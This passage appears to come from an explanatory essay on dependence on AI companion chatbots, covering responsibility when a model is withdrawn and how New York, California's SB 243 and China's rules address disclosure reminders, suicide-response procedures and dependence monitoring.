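The protests don't prove that those users were dependent, because people also complain when a company withdraws a product they merely like. Their distress was real whether or not they were dependent. A company that releases a model people become attached to has some responsibility for how it withdraws the model, and giving advance warning is a small part of that.

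### What the law requires

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. Operators must remind users that they aren't talking to a human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. They must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, likewise requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. An earlier version of the bill also restricted unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage excessive use, but legislators removed those restrictions before passing it.

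Timed reminders address long sessions better than dependence. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot for half an hour every night, and puts off a friend each time, would never reach the three-hour limit. Most users also already know they are talking to software, and knowing it doesn't prevent attachment.

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026, but a December 2025 draft dealt with dependence more directly than the final version. The draft would have barred providers from designing services with the goal of replacing social contact or encouraging addiction. It would also have required them to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, step in when they found signs of addiction, and remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

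Unlike a disclosure rule, a duty to assess dependence gives providers a reason to measure it. The duty also requires them to monitor intimate conversations closely, and some people may confide less if they know they're being monitored.
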